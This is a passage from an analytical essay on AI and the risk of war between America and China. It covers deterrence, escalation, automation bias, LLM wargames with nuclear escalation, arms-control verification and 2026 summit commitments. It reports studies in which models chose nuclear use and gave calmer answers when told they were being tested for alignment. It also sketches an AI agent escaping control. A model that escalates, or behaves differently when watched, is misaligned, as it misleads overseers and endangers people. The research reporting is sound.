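**Protect and pre-empt.** A state can defend its data centres, hide them, strengthen them or build spares. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the state left unprotected. Mueller also includes in this strategy destroying the rival's weapons first, which could start the war it is meant to avoid.

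Threatening to retaliate may be a cheaper way to deter attacks, since America and China already have powerful armed forces. But a state cannot punish a cyberattack if it does not know who was responsible. Threatening to damage the rival's AI industry in return might not deter an attack either, because a country that was losing the race would accept damage to its own programme if it could cripple the leader's.

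A state can reassure and reward a rival by sharing technology or being more open about its plans, so that the rival has more to lose by attacking. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the rival behaves well. He doubts they would achieve much between America and China at present.

The strategies can conflict, since a state cannot both shield its AI industry and leave it exposed to reassure a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a heavily protected programme would look like a bid for dominance. Mueller replies in effect that most protection adds little to a state's power to attack. The missile shields of the Cold War suggest that both can be right. A bunker for ordinary computers threatens nobody, but a rival that expected the computers to produce a decisive weapon would see the bunker as part of the threat. The ability to trace a secret attack seems useful under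 all three strategies.

Mazarr would replace MAIM with formal promises by America and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He does not expect either side to rely on the promises alone, so he also wants better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and a society that can withstand attacks and accidents. His plan depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate.

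Frelinger and Mueller propose a "rideout" strategy that is meant to work however fast AI advances. During the Cold War, a country whose missiles could survive a first strike did not have to fire them at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want America to prepare similarly for a rival's advances in AI, by making its own AI industry harder to disable and developing defences against new AI weapons as they appear. They do not propose to win the race or slow it down. A government that expected to survive a rival's lead would have less reason to attack and more time to check alarming reports.

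Companies would have to bear some of the cost, and Mueller expects them to resist measures that make them less efficient. New defences would also have to keep pace with weapons that AI might help design very quickly. And a country that could withstand a rival's lead might not survive an AI that the rival had lost control of, so it could still have a reason for sabotage.

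## Whether AI makes a crisis more likely to escalate

A government has to plan a strike on a rival's data centres, but it can also end up at war without planning to, when a crisis it was trying to contain escalates. Karl Mueller found it reassuring that a government still has to decide to fight, but AI could leave it less time to decide or give it bad advice.

Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI could be involved in decisions to go to war. In automated self-defence, a machine responds on its own to an apparent attack, for example when drones from two navies meet underwater or software responds to a cyberattack. In decision support, AI supplies forecasts or recommendations and a person decides.

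### Less time to decide

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take less than 15 minutes. AI that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time. But speed also helps attackers, and a government that fears losing its forces in the first minutes has a reason to let machines respond. If its rival does the same, two automated systems that nobody has tested together could react to each other before anyone could step in.

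Something similar happened on American stock markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes. Prices soon recovered, and the exchanges cancelled many of the strangest trades, but nobody can undo a missile strike. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* expects AI to improve commanders' picture of a battle, but warns that unintended clashes could leave too little time for diplomacy.

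AI could also raise false alarms. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes a night in September 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would attack with only five, and he knew that the system was new, so he correctly reported the warning as a false alarm.

False alarms of a missile attack are hard to avoid because real attacks are so rare. A system that checked for missiles every minute and was wrong once in a million checks would still raise a false alarm about every two years, and almost every alarm would be false. AI might lower the error rate, but it would have to learn from simulated attacks, since no country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another.

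### Trust in machine advice

Other officers might have believed the computer. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations automation bias. Erskine and Miller fear that language models will make it worse, because leaders may mistake fluent text for careful judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent reviews and tests of how people use such systems before armed forces rely on them.

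Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias by asking them to identify military aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew most.

Specialists may also pay too little attention to a machine's weaknesses. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through an imaginary crisis near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats approached an American aircraft carrier, and each team recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was inaccurate, and also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither difference had a significant effect on the teams' choices,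 though 48 teams may be too few to detect a small effect. In the second part of the game, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militiamen.

People can also make fatal mistakes when their computers give them correct information. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the plane was descending towards them, although the ship's computers showed it climbing.

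### Language models in the role of leaders

If officials tend to follow AI advice, it matters how readily language models recommend force. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2024. In each game, a single model played every country, with options ranging from friendly messages to nuclear attack, according to Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models in the test escalated and most occasionally chose extreme violence. It adds that a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results.

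Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan crisis scenario to three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The more capable GPT-4o matched the teams on only nine. It was more willing than they were to let the AI weapon pick targets, but also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the simulated members hardly disagreed. Describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome.

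The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. In each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

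GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. When games ended on a fixed turn, its most extreme step was typically threatening to destroy cities, compared with moving tactical nuclear weapons forward in games without a deadline. A safety test without time pressure could have missed this danger. But the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening plots, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

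Payne's rules encouraged escalation. The side that acted more forcefully usually gained territory, and territory decided most games. In one scenario, Payne told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. An accident rule sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one, never a milder one. This rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises Payne for including both in his totals for GPT-5.2, which had chosen a less extreme move each time. Payne discusses the accidents openly and accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

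Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a very different test and found nuclear use far less often:

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Games of up to 40 turns | Single multiple-choice decisions |
| Countries | Two imaginary ones | Real states |
| Reward for escalating | Territory, and often victory | None |
| Sample | 21 games, three models | About 380,000 answers, eight models |
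| Nuclear use | In 95% of games | In less than 2% of answers about escalation |

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a long crisis gives a model many chances to make a rare choice. Gemini had the highest rate of nuclear use in the multiple-choice test, at 1.9 percent. If it made 20 independent decisions in each crisis at that rate, it would use nuclear weapons at least once in about a third of them. Payne's rules and scenarios probably explain much of the remaining difference.

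Jensen and his co-authors also found that models threatened to use nuclear weapons in 8 to 22 percent of their answers about escalation. When they put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent some answers involved nuclear weapons and others did not. Models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies.

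RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other simulations with milder outcomes. Nuclear strikes in them were usually limited and aimed at military targets, and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

Small changes in wording can make a model more or less aggressive. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, most of them newer than Payne's, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, but civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 when it was included. An army that tells a model it is being tested for safety may therefore get calmer answers than it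 would in a real crisis.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion, while reminders of norms reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in different languages. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

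### What the games reveal about real leaders

Panda and Reddie argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between language models provide evidence about the models but not about human leaders. The models learned about nuclear strategy from published writing, much of which is about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and officials mostly keep their doubts private.

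Human players have been more cautious. Reid Pauly studied records of American Cold War wargames and found that senior officials and officers were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne's 95 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast of what presidents would do. It is more useful as a warning about the advice their staff might get from a model.

Wargames with human players have limits too. The players know that nobody will die, and few have ever had a president's responsibility. But a game can change what officials believe. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that a nuclear war could be controlled.

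### When machines take the risks

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) attributes the difference to what Russia lost each time. Losing a machine does less harm than losing a crew, so leaders feel less anger and have less need to deter further attacks.

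To test this, he ran war games in which national security professionals responded to an American military aircraft being shot down. The games were identical except that the aircraft had a crew in some and was a drone in others. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave, reports that every team proposed retaliatory strikes over the crewed aircraft and none did over the drone.

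A real case in 2019 was less clear-cut. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone, President Trump approved air strikes but called them off at the last moment. He said the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The absence of a pilot seems to have prevented the strikes, but the loss of the drone had still brought the two countries close to fighting.

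Governments also take more risks when they can use drones. Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. The overall risk of war depends on both the number of incidents and the chance that each one leads to war. Suppose that crewed aircraft cause ten dangerous incidents in a decade, each with a 2 percent chance of war. If drones tripled the number of incidents, the overall risk would fall only if the chance of war in each one dropped below about 0.7 percent.

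His findings concern drones that the other side shoots down. A drone that kills people gives the victims' government the usual reasons to retaliate, as the misfire in the Taiwan game could have done.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, examines the decision to start a war by modeling a confrontation between major powers over a third country. Autonomous weapons could encourage an attack by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting. The author considers none of these effects certain. In a survey experiment, robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russians' support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence against the common fear that the public will accept a war more easily if robots do the fighting, though it comes from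 one country and one hypothetical war.

Cheaper fighting leaves less room for a peaceful deal even if public opinion does not change. Suppose both states in Fearon's $100 example expect a 65 percent chance of victory. If war costs each side $20, each values war at $45, so both prefer an even split to fighting. If robots reduce that cost to $10 and the states remain equally overconfident, each values war at $55, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both.

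### Whether better intelligence would calm a crisis

AI could also correct such mistakes by helping governments see each other's forces more clearly. Thomas Mahnken and two colleagues proposed in 2020 that drones could keep the peace through "deterrence by detection". An attacker that cannot hide its preparations loses the advantage of surprise, and the defender has time to get ready.

American intelligence agencies detected Russia's forces gathering in 2021, and the government publicised their findings, but this did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine. Many American officials then expected Kyiv to fall within days. Satellite images gave an accurate count of Russian tanks, but they could not show how well either army would fight.

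Better sensors can also make a rival fear losing its ability to retaliate, as a World Economic Forum article (2018) warned. Much of the risk therefore depends on what the AI is looking for. Watching for tanks near a border makes a surprise attack harder, but tracking submarines and mobile missile launchers could make one easier.

### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

Peace researchers counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that work on AI and war pays too little attention to such conflicts. In their account, one of these conflicts leads directly to a great-power war only if great powers back opposite sides, the confrontation between them escalates, and attempts to defuse it fail.

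An example with invented numbers shows why the last step, in which leaders defuse a confrontation, matters. Suppose that 60 small wars are under way and great powers back opposite sides in six of them. Each of the six has a 5 percent chance of producing a serious confrontation this year, and leaders defuse 99 percent of confrontations. The chance of a great-power war is then about 0.3 percent a year. If AI made crises slightly harder to manage, so that leaders defused only 98 percent, the chance would double to about 0.6 percent.

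Kempkey and her co-authors think AI could make a crisis more likely to escalate. During the Cold War, leaders often had hours to respond, and they could deny what their allies or their own forces were doing. In the Korean War, for example, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American officials knew but kept quiet, partly to avoid public pressure for a wider war. Such secrets would be harder to keep if anyone could use AI to search satellite images and intercepted messages. Fabricated videos could also inflame the public on both sides.

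Kempkey and colleagues say that no proxy war of that period became a war between great powers, and they attribute this to crisis management, which in some cases barely succeeded. But Korea is an exception if China counts as a great power in 1950, because a war between two Korean governments led to three years of fighting between American and Chinese troops.

Smaller wars also let armies test military AI. Kempkey and her co-authors say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn from the battlefield, and they expect successful tests to speed up competition between the great powers. The effect on the risk of war depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders. Kempkey and her co-authors stress that they estimate the direction of each effect, not its size.

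Battlefield tests could reduce the danger that governments misjudge each other's AI, because they would have seen it in action. But they may learn the wrong lesson. European officers watched trenches and machine guns stop repeated attacks in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Many concluded that determined infantry could still break through, and their armies attacked on that assumption in 1914.

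## What rivals with different rules can agree on

The United States and China could make a crisis less dangerous by agreeing in advance on what they will let military AI do. But relying on such an agreement is risky for a government that can't check whether its rival is complying. Dodge and Hochberg think nobody can check promises about AI. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, agree that inspecting AI itself would fail, but they think the leading powers could settle for something narrower.

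### Why AI is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control depends on whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the technology is used. A rival can count warships from a distance because they look different from cargo ships. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations could also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accept these visits because nuclear work happens at a few special sites, where inspectors learn little about the country's other weapons or industries.

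AI is hard to control by agreement because the same model can plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army, and each may use it for much else. To check that a country was keeping an agreement, inspectors might need to see a model's algorithms, its training data and the ways the armed forces use it. A rival could use that information to copy the model or find weaknesses in the country's defences. Vaynman and Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating reveals too many secrets. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

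They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it could pass for a crewless cargo ship. An army could convert civilian drones for battle within hours by retraining their software.

### A cartel to mark military AI

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would make military AI recognisable rather than limit it. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or isolated networks, and design them so that an auditor could trace their decisions. Other countries would have to adopt the same standards to buy military AI from a member. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works similarly. Its members withheld sensitive nuclear technology from India until they granted it an exemption in 2008.

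Governments have in the past made military technology easier to distinguish from civilian technology, though not on purpose. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, while space agencies still launched liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground.

Companies might join an agreement to protect their sales. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. AI companies would likewise want to keep governments as customers.

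A watermark would identify the systems that carry it as military, but a member could leave other military systems unmarked. To find those, auditors would need the wide access that states refuse to give. American policy is also moving away from separating military and civilian AI, since Hegseth wants the armed forces to use the newest commercial models. An army that gains its advantage from the same AI as everyone else will not want to keep its own AI separate.

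Vaynman and Volpe accept that members would be tempted to cheat. They think a cartel could survive only if no member could keep a secret lead for long or gain much from one. In 2025, they expected China and America to stay roughly level and breakthroughs to become public quickly. Since then, the American lead has widened, and Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence on how far AI is speeding up its research. If AI offered a decisive advantage, the cartel would probably collapse.

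### Checking chips and data centres

Other researchers suggest inspecting the hardware. The chips that train leading models come from a few factories and fill buildings that satellites can see. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched the record. Because a fingerprint does not reveal the model, this could expose far less than inspecting the software would.

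Inspectors could check a small share of the chips. Suppose a country secretly used 2,000 of its 100,000 declared chips for a forbidden project. If inspectors examined 200 chips at random, they would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one of the 2,000. A sample of 200 would also be enough for a million chips if the country was misusing 2 percent of them.

However, sampling cannot find undeclared chips, whether a country smuggled them in or made them at home. Each side would have to declare its chips and let the other look for hidden data centres. Mauricio Baker, who compared AI treaties with nuclear ones in 2023, concluded that checking AI hardware could become about as manageable as past nuclear inspections, but only if governments developed the methods well before they needed them.

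A limit on computing power would also need regular tightening, because developers keep getting more out of the same chips. Hardware checks can show what a country trains but not how its soldiers use it. A single software setting may be all that separates a drone that waits for an operator's approval from one that does not, and the owner could change it after the inspectors left. Chip inspections are therefore better suited to limits on building more powerful AI than to promises of human control over weapons, which are mostly what governments have made so far.

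### Declarations and summits before 2026

In February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" on responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague. The United States also proposed its own declaration there, which calls on governments to test military AI, have senior officials oversee it, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By November 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. An early draft of the declaration called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

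At a second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint" that did include human control over nuclear weapons. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and this time neither the United States nor China did. None of these texts is legally binding.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Officials from the two countries had met in Geneva that May to discuss AI. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022.

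Biden and Xi gave up little in Lima when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Their statement does not define control or provide a way to verify it. It would also allow AI to analyse warnings of an attack, so a person could still launch missiles because of a machine's mistake. But each government's position is now on the public record.

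### Washington, September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). They met again in Washington in September. Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi used the visit to urge that AI remain under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

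Despite Trump's statement, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

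The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but China's own text did not use the term. The difference matters little for a dialogue but could matter a great deal in a treaty, because most researchers use "superintelligence" for something much more powerful than today's AI.

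If an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into China's power grid, for example, Washington could use the channel to explain that this was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. But Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

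The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. China announced this in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such links have failed before. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

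### Shenzhen, November 2026

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier. Trump also rejected global rules that might stifle AI, though that would still leave room for a deal with China alone. China's foreign ministry recorded both leaders' calls for cooperation but described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes.

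The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite agreement. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

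A rule that humans must control targeting is different from a rule that humans must decide whether to start a major operation. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the attack would satisfy the second rule but probably break the first. The second rule would change little, since American policy already allows autonomous weapons and few governments would let a machine start a major operation. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

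Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. In a joint declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026), the three presidents reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) notes that Reagan and Gorbachev made the same statement about nuclear war in 1985. The declaration does not mention AI, but the talks could give Russia a chance to join the promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima.

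| Commitment | Where it appears | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Both governments' accounts of the Lima meeting | A definition of control, and Russia |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments' statements | What counts as an incident |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications, September 2026 | China's statement that the two sides will sign it | A published text |
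| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's interview | What the guardrails are |
| Humans involved in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | Which decisions it covers |
| Dialogue on nuclear risks, November 2026 | Joint declaration with Russia | A timetable, and any mention of AI |

Public reports do not make clear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned, and they contain no sign that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

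### What the superpowers agreed in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about almost everything in politics but signed many agreements to reduce the risk of war. After the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In 1971, each promised to tell the other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and any unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems. These promises made it clear to both sides when to call, but the new AI channel has no such guidance.

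In 1972 the superpowers agreed on rules to keep their ships and aircraft from harassing or colliding with one another at sea. The rules needed no inspectors, because each crew could see what the other was doing. America and China could write similar rules for encounters between crewless ships or aircraft, such as limits on how close they may come to each other. This would avoid the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, since neither country would have to reveal its software.

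Limits on weapons were harder to agree on. In 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the Soviets offered three. The two governments agreed to ban only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. They relied on satellites to check compliance with their 1972 treaty on missile defence. In 1983 the Americans spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and six years later the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

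The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and biological research, like AI, has both civilian and military uses. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected in 1989. A secret military AI project would be hard to detect, like Biopreparat and unlike the Krasnoyarsk radar, unless it needed a very large data centre.

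By 1972 the superpowers were also more evenly matched in nuclear weapons than America and China are in AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) explain in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than America's or Russia's. It could likewise object to limits on AI training if they preserved an American lead.

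### Whether an agreement needs common rules on surveillance

The United States signed arms agreements with the Soviet Union without requiring Soviet leaders to loosen their control over their people first. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 countries, including the Soviet Union, promised to respect human rights and one another's borders. Soviet authorities later jailed many citizens who monitored whether the government kept this promise, but the superpowers continued their arms talks and signed another treaty in 1979. Demanding domestic changes could make an agreement fail. When Congress tied normal trade to freer emigration from the Soviet Union, Moscow gave up a trade agreement.

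Recent diplomacy has mostly kept surveillance and the risk of war apart. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin signed does not mention surveillance or human rights, and neither do the reported AI commitments from Washington and Shenzhen. The Seoul blueprint refers to human rights law but sets no rules for the police. A 2024 Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt national security. Amodei would require members of his coalition to reject AI-powered repression. The same requirement in an agreement on war risk would probably exclude China, whose participation matters most.

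Domestic surveillance could still make an agreement harder to verify. A government that reads its engineers' messages and tracks their movements is more likely to catch someone like Pasechnik before he can talk. An American engineer who discovered a secret violation could go to a newspaper or Congress. China would therefore be more likely to learn of American cheating than the reverse, and Americans might demand more inspections to compensate. The Soviet Union accepted regular inspections of its missile sites only in 1987, when Gorbachev was opening up Soviet society.

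Two rival countries could promise to keep their AI agents out of each other's nuclear command networks. A government might mistake spying on these networks for preparation to attack, so this promise would do more to prevent war than any rule on street cameras. Neither country could be sure that the other was keeping the promise, but a government that traced an intruder to its rival would know that the rival had broken it.
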